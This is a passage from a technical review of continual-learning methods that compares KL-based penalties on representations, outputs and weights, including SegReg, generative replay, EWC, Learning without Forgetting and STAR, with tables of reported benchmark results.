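For a standard Gaussian and a very large sample, this function equals e^(−ω²/2). *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (2026) defines the penalty as the squared difference between the two functions, averaged over several values of ω with weights e^(−ω²/2) and then over the random directions. *Stable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Isotropic Gaussian Representations* (2026) explains that drawing new directions at each iteration constrains the whole distribution on average, although each iteration checks only a few directions.

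The penalty stays finite for some distributions whose KL divergence from a Gaussian is infinite. If every projected value is zero, the penalty along that direction is about 0.16. If half of the values are −1 and half are +1, it is about 0.04. The second example shows that the test penalises tight class clusters, which SegReg's class-mean term encourages. The test's small weight probably helps to limit this conflict.

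Vaish and colleagues choose a Gaussian because it has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given mean and covariance, and so adds the least structure beyond them. This theorem about entropy does not establish that a Gaussian target reduces forgetting, which depends on where individual scans and classes end up in the representation space.

In the experiments, a segmentation network was trained on prostate, heart and hippocampus scans from one source after another. RWalk, like elastic weight consolidation (EWC), penalises changes to important weights. Each cell gives the final average Dice score, followed by backward transfer.

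| Method | Prostate | Heart | Hippocampus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 75.0 / −8.1 | 88.1 / −5.0 | 55.4 / −32.7 |
| RWalk | 77.5 / −6.6 | 87.4 / −7.1 | 52.5 / −35.1 |
| EWC | 44.1 / −18.9 | 88.8 / 0.5 | 85.0 / 0.0 |
| SegReg | 79.6 / −5.1 | 90.5 / −5.2 | 82.1 / −10.5 |
| SegReg with EWC | 69.3 / −8.9 | 89.9 / 0.2 | 87.3 / −0.3 |
| Replay | 82.4 / −2.4 | 91.0 / 0.2 | 88.6 / −0.6 |

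SegReg had a higher final score than plain sequential training on all three organs, and on the hippocampus it removed about two thirds of the forgetting. Replay had the highest final score on all three. EWC had a higher score than SegReg on the hippocampus and no forgetting there, but it did very badly on the prostate. Combining SegReg and EWC gave the best result without replay on the hippocampus, but on the prostate the combination scored ten points lower than SegReg alone.

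SegReg did not reduce forgetting on the heart scans. Backward transfer was −5.2, compared with −5.0 for plain training. SegReg's final score was higher than plain training's because the network learned each source better when it first trained on it. With two stages, the average score immediately after each stage works out to 93.1 for SegReg and 90.6 for plain training. EWC prevented the forgetting but ended with a lower score than SegReg.

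SegReg also improves networks that train only once, so some of its advantage when training on sequences of tasks may have little to do with drift. When Vaish and colleagues trained on one source and tested on the others, SegReg raised the Dice score by an average of 8.4 points for the prostate, 4.3 for the hippocampus and 1.7 for the heart. In one prostate transfer, the score rose from 10.2 to 48.5. The reported standard deviations measure variation between tasks, not between repeated training runs, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

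### Evenly spread features without useful classes

A different test of the same idea gave much worse results. In *Degradation of Feature Space in Continual Learning*, Lanza, Pereira and colleagues (2026) added a penalty that encourages isotropy, meaning equal variance in every direction of feature space, to a method that already used replay and distillation. They trained it on CIFAR-100 and on CIFAR-10, a similar set with 10 classes, introducing the classes in two, three or five stages.

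With CIFAR-10 in five stages, accuracy was 70.6% without the penalty and 14.7%, 25.9% and 31.4% with weights of 0.5, 1 and 2. At a weight of 0.5, the isotropy score rose from 0.02 to 0.97 out of a maximum of 1, so the features had almost exactly the intended shape, but accuracy was close to the 10% expected from guessing. Lanza and colleagues trained a new linear classifier on the final features before measuring accuracy, so an outdated head cannot explain the failure. The features were no longer linearly separable by class.

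When CIFAR-100 was split into five stages, the penalty barely changed accuracy, which was between 41.8% and 42.4% with it and 42.7% without it. With two stages, a penalty weight of 2 raised accuracy from 56.4% to 57.1%, but a weight of 0.5 lowered it to 42.5%.

These results do not directly contradict SegReg's. Lanza and colleagues added new classes at each stage, while Vaish and colleagues kept the same organ and changed the source of the scans. The isotropy penalty also constrains only variances, and it was used without SegReg's strong pull towards class means. But the CIFAR-10 result shows that a network can match a fixed target distribution almost perfectly and still lose what it needs for classification, so SegReg's class term may be essential to its success.

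### When the proportions of the classes change

If pneumonia accounts for half of the old scans and a tenth of the new ones, as in the earlier example, perfect alignment forces a shared head's error rates on the old and new scans to add up to at least 0.4.

With imperfect alignment, the shares of scans that the head reports as pneumonia at the two hospitals can differ by at most the total variation between the two sets of representations. Pinsker's inequality then gives

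error on old + error on new ≥ 0.4 − √(KL/2)

where the KL is the marginal one, in either direction. At 0.02 nats the errors must add up to at least 0.30. They can vanish only if the KL is at least 0.32 nats, so a penalty strong enough to push it below that level makes errors unavoidable.

The upper bound of Nguyen and colleagues accounts for this case through its label term. The KL for pairs (z, y) is at least the KL for the labels alone, which is 0.37 nats here in the direction KL(new‖old). If training reduces the KL for z to zero, the KL for y given z must therefore be at least 0.37 nats. The penalty then reduces the KL for z but increases the KL for y given z, which it does not measure.

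Zhao and colleagues looked for this effect by using DANN to adapt digit classifiers between three datasets with different proportions of the ten digits. In all four transfers, accuracy on the new dataset rose quickly within the first ten iterations and then slowly declined, even though training accuracy on the old one kept rising. The theory predicts this pattern when alignment continues for too long, although ordinary overfitting to the old dataset could produce a similar curve.

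### When the labelling rule changes

Alignment also fails if the same scan should get a different label in each domain. Suppose a hospital lowers its threshold for an enlarged heart, which changes the diagnosis for 10% of scans. If the patients and the scanner stay the same, the representations are already aligned and the marginal KL is zero. Yet any shared head whose only input is the scan must be wrong under one of the two rules for each affected scan, so its two error rates add up to at least 0.1. The label term in the bound is infinite here, because a label certain under one rule has zero probability under the other.

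A change in the labelling rule is easy to confuse with a fault in the encoder. *DIRL* (2020), a method for transferring robot skills from simulation to reality, uses the term "cross label matching" for alignment that places one class's features where another's belong. This can happen even when the labelling rule for the raw inputs is the same in both domains, as in the counterexample by Zhao and colleagues, and a better encoder could then remove the error.

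True labels from both domains can reveal either problem, but predicted labels may hide it. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* notes that missing labels are commonly replaced with the old classifier's predictions on the new data. If the classifier gives the true label zero probability, the label term is infinite even when the marginals match perfectly, and training on such labels can reduce accuracy further. When the rule has changed, the old classifier will reproduce the old rule. The network can satisfy both rules only if it has a way to select the one that applies, such as a separate head for each hospital.

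## Anchoring the encoder on old inputs

Old scans are the natural inputs for anchoring the encoder. If they are no longer available, a network can generate substitutes. Ramapuram and colleagues built their lifelong variational autoencoder to generate such substitutes.

### A teacher that generates the old data

With q(z|x) for the encoder's distribution and p(x|z) for the decoder's, training maximises the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which never exceeds the log-probability that the model gives to an image x:

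ELBO = average of ln p(x|z) − KL( q(z|x) ‖ prior )

The average rewards accurate reconstruction. The KL term keeps the representations close to a fixed prior distribution, so that decoding a random draw from the prior gives an image similar to the training images.

When a new data set arrives, training proceeds as follows:

1. The current model stops training and becomes the teacher, and the previous teacher is discarded.
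2. A student starts from a copy of the teacher's weights.
3. If there have been k earlier data sets, each training image is a real new one with probability 1/(k + 1). Otherwise the teacher generates it.
4. The student maximises the ELBO on both kinds of image, minus a penalty KL(student‖teacher) that compares the two encoders on each generated image.

For the tenth data set, a tenth of the images are real, so all ten data sets have equal weight. Storage does not grow with the number of data sets, because only two models exist at any time. On a set of 44,218 face photographs, an epoch took 57 seconds, compared with 43 for an ordinary autoencoder.

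The generated images serve both as replay, through the ELBO, and as inputs for the anchor. If the student forgets less than a network trained only on new data, either the replay or the anchor could be the reason.

### Only the discrete part is anchored

The usual prior for such a model is a single Gaussian, which works poorly when the old data form several clusters. A sample that falls between two clusters gives an image that belongs to neither. The teacher also rarely samples clusters far from the centre, so the student forgets them. Ramapuram and colleagues therefore split z into a discrete part, which ideally identifies the data set, and a continuous part for the remaining variation between images. The teacher can then generate the same number of images for each old data set by fixing the discrete part.

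The final objective is

ELBO on new and generated images − KL(student‖teacher) for the discrete part on generated images − 0.01 × information term

The information term discourages the model from storing everything in the continuous part and ignoring the discrete one. No term ties the student's continuous part to the teacher's. If a generated image shows a shoe, the penalty keeps it in the shoe category, but the student can change how it represents differences between shoes. With ten data sets, the penalty anchors a distribution over ten categories, which is more like a classifier's output than a vector of several hundred features.

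The student gets one extra category for each new data set. To compare the two encoders, Ramapuram and colleagues give this category a probability of zero under the teacher. The reverse KL is then infinite if the student gives the new category any probability for an old image, so a working implementation has to replace the zero with a small positive number. If the student gives the new category a probability of 1%, the penalty is 0.08 nats when the replacement is 10⁻⁶ and 0.22 nats when it is 10⁻¹². The student can still assign new images to the category, because the penalty applies only to generated images.

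In the other direction, KL(teacher‖student), the same 1% would give only 0.01 nats. But Ramapuram and colleagues trained models ten times with each direction and found no difference. The student may have stayed too close to the teacher for the direction to matter. For example, if a probability moves from 0.50 to 0.55, the KL is 0.005 nats either way.

### The Bayesian reading

In Bayesian inference, the posterior distribution after one data set serves as the prior for the next. Ramapuram and colleagues interpret their penalty in the same way, with the teacher's distribution replacing the fixed prior on generated images. They support this with a lemma:

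KL(student‖teacher) = KL(transformed student‖prior) + constant

where the constant depends only on the teacher. For Gaussians this is easy to see. If the teacher's distribution for an image has mean m and standard deviation s, subtracting m and dividing by s turns it into the standard Gaussian prior. Applying the same transformation to the student leaves the KL unchanged.

The final objective anchors only the discrete part, and for that part the lemma fails unless the teacher's distribution is uniform. With ten categories and a uniform prior, the KL to the prior is at most ln 10, or 2.3 nats. But if the teacher gives one category a probability of 0.001, KL(student‖teacher) can reach 6.9 nats. The constant cannot account for the difference, because the lemma's left side, KL(student‖teacher), is zero when student and teacher agree, so the constant cannot be positive.

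The final objective also keeps the ordinary prior term for generated images and adds the teacher term to it, whereas the Bayesian argument replaces the prior term with the teacher term. The argument is a reasonable motivation for the penalty but does not imply it.

### Results against a weight penalty

Ramapuram and colleagues compared their model with an autoencoder that used EWC, which penalises weight changes, on two measures where lower is better. The negative ELBO is an upper bound on the average negative log-probability of the test images. The Fréchet distance compares the means and covariances of a trained classifier's features for real and generated images, so it reflects both realism and variety.

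For a sequence of similar data sets, they used Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing, and introduced its ten classes one at a time. Their model did at least as well as EWC on the negative ELBO and better on the Fréchet distance. They repeated the experiment with handwritten digits, again one class at a time:

| Method | Negative ELBO (nats) | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|
| EWC | 149 | 193.09 |
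| Lifelong autoencoder | 165 | 128.42 |

Here the lifelong autoencoder generated better images, but EWC's ELBO was 16 nats better. This seems to conflict with the paper's claim that the new method does no worse than EWC even in the worst case.

The dissimilar sequence consisted of five versions of the digits, four with the pixels rearranged, each in a different fixed order. Features learned on one version are of little use for the next, and EWC holds in place weights that must change to learn the new one. The lifelong autoencoder beat EWC on both measures, and only models with access to the old data did better. The paper plots these results as curves and gives no figures for the gap.

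Neither comparison isolates the KL penalty. The EWC objective, as the paper writes it, covers only images from the new data set, while the lifelong autoencoder also trains on generated images resembling the old data, so replay may account for much of the autoencoder's advantage. An ablation on digits comes closer, comparing the full model with one without the information term and one without both that term and the KL penalty. The full model generated the best images, but the ablation used a single random seed, and no version dropped the KL penalty alone.

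### Should the decoder be anchored too?

Ramapuram and colleagues also tried a KL penalty between the student's and teacher's decoders, but it made both measures worse on the clothing sequence. They suspect it conflicts with the reconstruction term, which already trains the student's decoder to reproduce the teacher's images.

They contrast this with VASE, a related autoencoder in which, by their account, anchoring the decoder helped. Achille, Eccles and colleagues (2018) described VASE in *Life-Long Disentangled Representation Learning with Cross-Domain Latent Homologies*. It generates old images from an earlier snapshot of itself, which they call dreaming. One penalty keeps its encoder close to the snapshot's in Wasserstein distance, and another keeps its decoder close in KL divergence.

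The ablation switches dreaming on and off as a whole, so it does not isolate the decoder penalty's effect. It also varies clustering, which infers which data set a batch of images comes from, and masking, which sets aside features that the current data do not use so that training does not overwrite them. The table gives the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, of classifiers trained on the representation during a sequence of moving clothing, then digits, then moving digits.

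| Other components | Drop without dreaming | Drop with dreaming |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Clustering | 13.9 | 12.9 |
| Masking | 24.5 | 25.2 |
| Clustering and masking | 28.1 | 5.4 |

Dreaming alone made almost no difference relative to the reported spreads of 2.8 and 1.9 points. Together with the other two components, it removed most of the forgetting. In a shorter sequence of digits, clothing and digits again, dreaming alone increased the drop from 4.4 to 6.0 points. Adding it to the other two components reduced the drop from 5.9 to 0.9 points.

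Ramapuram and colleagues attribute the different results for the decoder to class labels in VASE, but VASE infers the identity of each data set from the images themselves. The difference may instead come from the objectives. In VASE, the generated images enter the autoencoder's loss only through the two penalties, so without the decoder penalty the decoder could lose its ability to generate old images. In the lifelong autoencoder, the ELBO already preserves this ability, so a decoder penalty is largely redundant. If this explanation is right, the two findings are compatible.

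### From images to features and prompts

*Continual Classification Learning Using Generative Models* (2018) extended the lifelong autoencoder to classification. The teacher generates images with their labels, and the same KL(student‖teacher) penalty compares the two encoders. The paper presents the penalty partly as a way to speed up training.

Image generators worked poorly on larger data sets, so later work generated features instead. *Looking through the past* (Khan, Cygert and colleagues, 2023) builds on a method called brain-inspired replay, in which a pretrained, frozen feature extractor processes each image and a variational autoencoder learns to generate such features for the old classes. The paper adds "latent distillation", a squared-error penalty between the old and new encoders' representations of each generated feature vector. This penalty is the special case of KL with equal,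 fixed variances.

*Understanding Catastrophic Interference* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses KL itself to align two models. A partial model learns from the tasks up to a given point, and a full model learns from all of them. Each turns an image's features into a Gaussian over 24 latent variables. After the two models have been trained separately, the method, ICON, minimises KL(full‖partial) between their Gaussians for the same inputs. Only the full model makes predictions at test time.

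The most recent of these penalties, in *Learning Probabilistic Prompt for Continual Learning*, needs no old inputs. The image network stays frozen, and training adjusts only the prompts and the classifier. Each prompt has its own Gaussian distribution, and the network mixes them according to how close they are to the current image's features. The penalty compares each prompt distribution with its version from the previous training step, using KL(old‖new).

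Each paper reports average accuracy, in percent, with and without its penalty. The benchmarks and types of average differ between papers, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Method | Benchmark | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent distillation (Khan and colleagues) | CIFAR-100, 50 classes and then five groups of ten | 56.21 | 58.46 |
| ICON (Li and colleagues) | CIFAR-100, ten groups of ten | 75.94 | 87.07 |
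| ICON (Li and colleagues) | ImageNet-100, ten groups of ten | 74.85 | 88.91 |
| Probabilistic prompts, mixed | ImageNet-R, ten groups of twenty | 79.98 | 80.23 |
| Probabilistic prompts, not mixed | ImageNet-R, ten groups of twenty | 78.73 | 79.79 |

### What the ablations did not control

The gain of 2.25 points from latent distillation is probably real, but it may not carry over to other networks. Khan and colleagues tested the penalty only on a model that already had another new term, which matches the representations of real features and their reconstructions. They also froze the feature extractor after training it on the first 50 classes, so most of the network could not drift. The ablation does not report the spread between runs, but the complete method scored 59.78% there and 59.05% in the main comparison, which suggests that differences of less than a point mean little.

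ICON's gains of 11 and 14 points are by far the largest, but they are the hardest to interpret as evidence for anchoring. Both models keep training while the KL divergence shrinks, so neither is a fixed anchor, and the penalty could fall because the partial model moves towards the full one. This did no visible harm in a test on artificial data, where the full model's reconstruction error fell by 35% and the partial model's stayed the same.

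ICON also stores real images, 2,000 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet-100. The full model's objective covers every task, and its classifier uses the class names from all tasks, including names an ordinary sequential learner would not have seen yet. Without the KL term, ICON scored lower than all six published methods in the comparison, the weakest of which reached 78.65% on CIFAR-100 and 79.14% on ImageNet-100. Some of the gain from adding the term may therefore come from repairing a weakness in ICON's design.

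Li and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, training can recover the latent variables that the two models share, up to an invertible transformation. This transformation could flip the sign of a feature, as in the earlier example of two classes that swap places, so the theorem does not guarantee that a fixed head will keep working.

With probabilistic prompts, the penalty added 0.25 points to the full method, less than the standard deviation between runs (0.49 without the penalty and 0.31 with it). Without mixing, it added 1.06 points, with standard deviations of 0.51 and 0.63. The drop in forgetting reported earlier is clearer.

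That fall may have little to do with remembering old tasks. The anchor is only one step old, so the penalty's gradient pushes each prompt distribution back towards where it was before the last update, which slows training. A lower learning rate would also make successive steps smaller, but the ablation does not test one. It also does not test an anchor saved at the end of the previous task, which would limit the total movement since then.

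### The anchor depends on its inputs

An anchor protects the encoder only on the inputs it receives, so a rare disease that never appears in the generated scans has no direct protection. Rare diseases can also disappear gradually. If each new model generates hernias 90% as often as the one before, their share falls to 39% of the original after nine rounds. The discrete categories of the lifelong autoencoder prevent this loss between data sets, because the designer sets the number of images for each data set, but they do not prevent it within a data set.

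Errors in the generated data also accumulate. By the time the lifelong autoencoder learns its tenth data set, the images that represent the first have passed through nine generators, each after the first trained on the output of the one before. If every generator shifts a feature by 0.1 standard deviations in the same direction, the total shift is 0.9 standard deviations. Ramapuram and colleagues observed a slow decline in their model and attributed it mainly to poor generated images, whose errors compound in this way. *On the Dangers of Bootstrapping Generation for Continual Learning and Beyond* (2025) argues that even the best current methods of generative replay cannot remove the error that synthetic data introduce.

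This decline can happen even when the student closely matches its teacher, because the teacher was itself the student one stage earlier, and small moves in the same direction can add up to a large one. VASE renews its snapshot even more often. In the ablation, it did so every 500 steps, or 300 times per data set, although Achille and colleagues found that this interval had little effect on the results.

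Storing real inputs lets the designer avoid a moving anchor. Kazanskii's FlowLess-R ties each replayed sample to one fixed earlier representation. Anchoring this strictly can hinder new learning, as Si and Qin found when they anchored old representations during replay.

Several methods try to improve the generated data instead. Khan and colleagues pass each generated feature vector through the old autoencoder ten times before using it. This brought the representations of generated features closer to those of real ones and raised accuracy from 58.46% to 59.78%, although a small number of passes lowered accuracy. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) discusses diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many steps. Simple replay can damage these models because the noise removal drifts from task to task, and matching the old model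 at every step reduces the damage. *Lifelong Generative Learning via Knowledge Reconstruction* (2022) trains only on current data, without generated samples.

*Data-Free Continual Learning for World Action Model with Rectified Generative Replay* (2026) compares generated data with real data directly. It tests replay without an anchor on representations, but an anchor would depend on the same inputs. A robot model learned ten simulated tasks in sequence while replaying either real demonstrations or ones it had generated. With a buffer of one real episode, success on three of the tasks fell to between 22% and 42% after later training. With generated episodes, no task fell below 50%. With 20 or more real episodes, real replay did better. It kept every task above 80%, while generated replay lagged on a few early tasks, especially the first, where performance kept drifting as training continued.

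Long sequences are especially difficult to generate. *World Action Models Enable Continual Imitation Learning with Recurrent Generative Replays* (2026) reports that its main bottleneck is that generated observations deteriorate over long episodes. If a hospital is allowed to keep even a modest number of old scans, and these include the rare diseases, they are probably a better basis for an anchor than generated scans.

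## Penalties on representations, outputs and weights compared

Training changes a network's weights, which changes its representations, which changes its outputs. A change at one stage may not affect the next, because many weight settings give a scan the same features and many feature vectors lead to the same diagnosis. Freezing the weights therefore preserves the representations and outputs too, but if only the outputs are frozen, the encoder can still rearrange any features that the head ignores. The KL divergence connects penalties on weights, representations and outputs, but only under conditions that ordinary training can break.

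### From representations to outputs

Suppose that the encoder is probabilistic and the head is fixed. For every single scan,

KL between old and new outputs ≤ KL between old and new representations

in either direction. This is the data-processing inequality again, applied to one scan instead of the whole archive. The proof considers pairs (z, y), where the encoder draws z and the head then draws a diagnosis y. The KL for pairs equals the KL for z plus the average KL for y given z, and the latter is zero because the head is the same on both sides. Ignoring z cannot increase the KL, and what remains is the KL for y.

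For example, suppose a scan's feature z has a mean of 1 under the old encoder and 0.5 under the new one, with a standard deviation of 1 under both, and the head reports pneumonia whenever z is positive. The KL between the representations is 0.125 nats. The probability of a pneumonia report falls from 0.84 to 0.69, so the forward KL between the outputs is only 0.06 nats.

If the head trains too, the average KL for y given z is no longer zero, and the bound becomes

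KL between outputs ≤ KL between representations + average KL between the two heads' predictions at the same z

A penalty on representations does not limit the extra term. If training reverses the sign of the head and leaves the encoder unchanged, the KL between representations is zero, but the probability of a pneumonia report falls from 0.84 to 0.16 and the output KL is 1.14 nats. The bound can also be very loose. In the earlier example, where the head adapts to the shift, both terms on the right-hand side are large but no output changes.

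With an ordinary deterministic encoder, the KL between two different representations is infinite, so the inequality gives no useful bound on the output KL. We can instead calculate one directly. If a fixed head turns the score w·z + b into a probability through the logistic function, and the features of a scan move by d, the output KL is at most (w·d)²/8. Only movement along w affects this diagnosis, but a squared-error penalty on features restricts movement equally in every direction.

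### From outputs to weights

For a small change δ in the weights, the output KL has a simple approximation:

KL(old‖new) ≈ ½ δᵀFδ

F, the Fisher information matrix, is the gradient of ln p(y|x) with respect to the weights, multiplied by its own transpose and averaged over old inputs x and outputs y drawn from the old model. Michel proves the relation by differentiating the KL. The KL is zero at δ = 0 and never negative, so its first derivative there is also zero, and its second derivative there is F. The approximation is the same for KL(new‖old), so the direction of the KL doesn't matter for small steps.

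*Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (2018) keeps only the diagonal of F, which gives one importance value F_i for each weight θ_i:

KL(old‖new) ≈ ½ Σ F_i (θ_i − θ_old,i)²

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) uses this penalty, multiplied by a coefficient λ. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues derived it from Bayesian inference instead in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016). They treated the posterior distribution of the weights after the old task as the prior for the new one, and approximated it by a Gaussian centred on the old weights. The penalty pulls each weight towards its old value, more strongly where the old outputs are more sensitive to that weight. In a test on digits with rearranged pixels, a penalty of equal strength on every weight preserved much of the performance on the old task but prevented the network from learning the new one properly. With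 EWC, the network learned the new task and still performed well on the old one.

A network with one weight, θ, shows where the approximation fails. If the network gives pneumonia the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), the Fisher information is F = p(1 − p). At θ = 5, the network is confident (p = 0.993), and F = 0.0066.

| Change in θ | New probability | ½Fδ² (nats) | Exact KL(old‖new) (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
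| −0.5 | 0.989 | 0.0008 | 0.0010 |
| −5 | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.65 |
| −10 | 0.007 | 0.33 | 4.93 |
| +5 | 0.99995 | 0.083 | 0.027 |

The quadratic approximation is reasonable for the smallest step but about 15 times too small for a step that reverses the diagnosis. A confident network's outputs barely change near its current weights, so the Fisher information is low and doesn't reflect the steep region further away. The quadratic penalty is also symmetric, so it penalises a step equally whether the step makes the network more certain or leaves it undecided.

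Kirkpatrick and colleagues found signs of this overconfidence in their own method. They trained an agent on one Atari game and then added noise to its weights. Noise that mostly spared the weights the Fisher information marked as important did less damage than uniform noise, so the Fisher information identified weights that mattered. Noise confined to directions that were irrelevant according to the Fisher information should have done no damage, but it did as much as the noise that mostly spared the important weights.

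Keeping only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix adds another error. If the output depends on the sum of two weights, raising one by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 leaves the output unchanged, yet EWC penalises it. Raising both by 0.1 produces twice the KL that EWC estimates. *Normative Loss Landscape Navigation* (2026) criticises weight penalties for relying on such pointwise approximations and describes a replay method that keeps some of the interactions between weights.

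Many implementations also compute F incorrectly. The definition averages over labels drawn from the model, but *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* and *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) use the labels in the data, which gives the "empirical" Fisher information. In the one-weight example, if every training scan shows pneumonia, the empirical value is (1 − p)², about 150 times smaller than the true value. Popular software libraries also sum the gradients of a whole batch before squaring them, so gradients with opposite signs cancel.

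van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, measured the effect on CIFAR-10, split into five tasks with separate heads. Final accuracy was 84.9% with the exact calculation, 84.6% with the exact calculation on only 500 images, 83.4% with the batch shortcut and 69.5% without EWC. With standard errors of about 0.7 points, the benefit of EWC is much clearer than the benefit of computing it exactly. The best value of λ, however, differed by orders of magnitude between versions in a similar test on digits. A researcher who copies λ from a paper with another implementation can therefore make EWC look much worse than it is.

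The approximation is good only for short steps, so some methods limit the size of each step. *Natural continual learning* (2021) combines a weight penalty with a limit on each update, both based on the same approximate posterior. Michel derives an update rule with a similar purpose and reports much less forgetting than with ordinary gradient descent. As with R_T, limiting each step does not by itself limit the total change.

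### The old model's answers as targets

Computing the output KL directly avoids the quadratic approximation, but it requires inputs. EWC summarises the old inputs in F while they are still available, but this summary is accurate only near the old weights. A penalty on outputs stays exact however far the weights move from their old values, but only for the inputs available during the new stage.

Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, used the new task's own images as those inputs. Their method has three steps:

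1. Run each new image through the old network and record its probabilities for the old classes.
2. Add a head for the new task and train it alone until it converges.
3. Train all the weights on the new labels, while also training the old head to reproduce the recorded probabilities.

The loss for the old head raises each probability to the power 1/2 and rescales the results to sum to 1, so 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.75 and 0.25. This gives small probabilities more influence. The loss is the cross-entropy between the softened old and new distributions, which equals KL(old‖new) plus a constant, so it is a forward KL penalty.

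Li and Hoiem started from a network trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, with about 57% accuracy. They compared their method with Less Forgetting Learning, which penalises changes in the features and freezes the old head. The table gives the ImageNet accuracy lost, in percentage points, after training on each new task.

| New task | Output penalty | Feature penalty, frozen head | Fine-tuning | Joint training |
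|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| Indoor scenes | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 0.7 |
| Bird species | 2.3 | 4.2 | 6.1 | 1.7 |
| Handwritten digits | 7.3 | 10.2 | 10.1 | 0.1 |

With the everyday objects, which closely resemble ImageNet's classes, the output penalty was nearly as good as joint training. It did worst with digits. Joint training lost only 0.1 points there, so the network had enough capacity for both tasks and the inputs caused the problem. An ImageNet classifier's outputs on pictures of digits contain little information about how it distinguishes dog breeds, so matching them leaves most of that ability unprotected. Shi and Wang's bounds predict this weakness.

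The feature penalty meets the fixed-head condition, but it also uses only the new images, and it gave no protection against forgetting on the digits. It did worse than the output penalty on all four new tasks, by 0.4 to 2.6 points. But when Li and Hoiem started from a network trained on photographs of places, the feature penalty retained slightly more old-task performance than the output penalty in two of three cases, though it still learned the new tasks less well.

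Penalising the squared change in weights gave a worse trade-off between old and new accuracy than penalising changes in the outputs. Li and Hoiem suggest that many small weight changes can combine into a large change in the outputs. Fine-tuning on birds with a tenth of the usual learning rate in the shared layers also did worse, reaching 52.2% on ImageNet and 54.9% on birds, compared with 54.7% and 57.7% with the output penalty. The choice of loss for comparing the outputs made little difference, which suggests that KL has no special advantage over other reasonable measures here.

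Unfamiliar inputs can also make the old model unreliable. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale features using means and variances from the training data. A frozen teacher keeps the values from the old data, so its features for new images have the wrong scale, and the penalty pushes the student to imitate the error. Szatkowski, Pyla and colleagues, in *Adapt Your Teacher*, let the teacher update these statistics, but not its weights, on the new images, which makes it better suited to them but no longer a fixed reference. On CIFAR-100 in twenty tasks, average accuracy rose from 31.9% to 36.0% and forgetting fell from 34.7 to 23.3 points. The advantage grew when they added more noise to the images of every second task. On a subset of ImageNet where half of the classes came in the first task, the change could increase forgetting, in one case from 9.9 to 14.6 points.

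### A comparison without replay

Smith, Tian and colleagues compared penalties on representations, outputs and weights, using the same network and data, in *A Closer Look at Rehearsal-Free Continual Learning*. An 18-layer residual network learned CIFAR-100 in ten groups of ten classes, with one head for all classes and no stored images. In the table, within-task forgetting is the loss of accuracy when the network chooses only among the ten classes of one group. Output distillation is Li and Hoiem's method with a separate yes-or-no probability for each class, and the other penalties are added to it. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

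| Method | Final accuracy | Within-task forgetting | Final accuracy, pre-trained | Within-task forgetting, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8.6 | 63.4 | 8.5 | 67.6 |
| Output distillation | 25.2 | 27.2 | 26.6 | 34.3 |
| With feature distillation | 19.1 | 26.5 | 23.5 | 25.3 |
| With EWC | 22.7 | 7.8 | 31.1 | 12.2 |
| With equal weight penalty | 21.6 | 15.4 | 35.6 | 15.0 |

Smith and colleagues conclude that weight penalties protect the encoder and output distillation protects the head. Adding EWC cut within-task forgetting from 27.2 to 7.8 points and kept the layers' responses to images from the first group closer to their original form. Output distillation kept the head from assigning nearly every image to the most recent classes.

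The weight penalty, EWC, protected the encoder only when combined with output distillation. Without distillation, EWC had a final accuracy of 7.7% and within-task forgetting of 58.5 points, hardly better than no penalty. The loss on the new labels also mattered. With the usual softmax, where raising one class's probability lowers the others', EWC and distillation together reached only 7.3% accuracy.

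Feature distillation, the closest of these methods to a KL penalty on representations, did worst. Penalising the squared distance between old and new features on the new images lowered accuracy by six points without noticeably reducing within-task forgetting. The penalty never compared the features of old images, and including them might have changed the result.

Pre-training on ImageNet reversed the ranking of the weight penalties and plain distillation. Forgetting changed much less than the ability to learn new classes. Smith and colleagues explain that pre-trained features are already useful for later classes, so the network can learn them with little change to its weights. Results were similar for a transformer pre-trained on ImageNet and evaluated on ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, cartoons and other unusual images. The equal weight penalty reached 76.1%, output distillation 66.7%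 and EWC 64.7%, compared with 77.1% for joint training. Unlike EWC, the equal penalty had the advantage of pulling the weights towards their pre-trained values from the first task onwards.

The gap to joint training, which reached 56.2%, remained large on CIFAR-100. How penalties compare with replay depends on the kind of replay. In a further comparison, output distillation scored 24.6% without stored images, simple replay of 2,000 images scored 24.0%, and replay with distillation scored 27.4%. A method that synthesises old images from the trained network reached 33.7%. The weight penalty with pre-training scored 34.4%, but the replay methods had no pre-training, so its higher score doesn't show that a penalty can replace replay.

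### Making the outputs less sensitive to the weights

Eskandar, Imtiaz and colleagues (2025), in *STAR*, combine an output penalty with replay, and use it to prepare for later changes. Most penalties compare the current model with an earlier one. STAR compares the current model with a slightly altered copy of itself:

penalty = largest KL(current outputs‖outputs after a weight change δ), over all δ of limited size

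The sum runs over stored old images that the network classifies correctly. The method finds a damaging δ by adding a little noise to the weights and then taking one step in the direction that increases the KL most. It needs the noise because the KL and its gradient are both zero at δ = 0. It then computes the gradient of the penalty at the altered weights and uses it to update the original weights.

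When the weights change by a small distance d, the largest possible KL divergence is about ½d² times the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix F. EWC limits changes to the weights without trying to reduce F, whereas STAR moves the network towards weights where F is smaller, so that later updates cause less forgetting.

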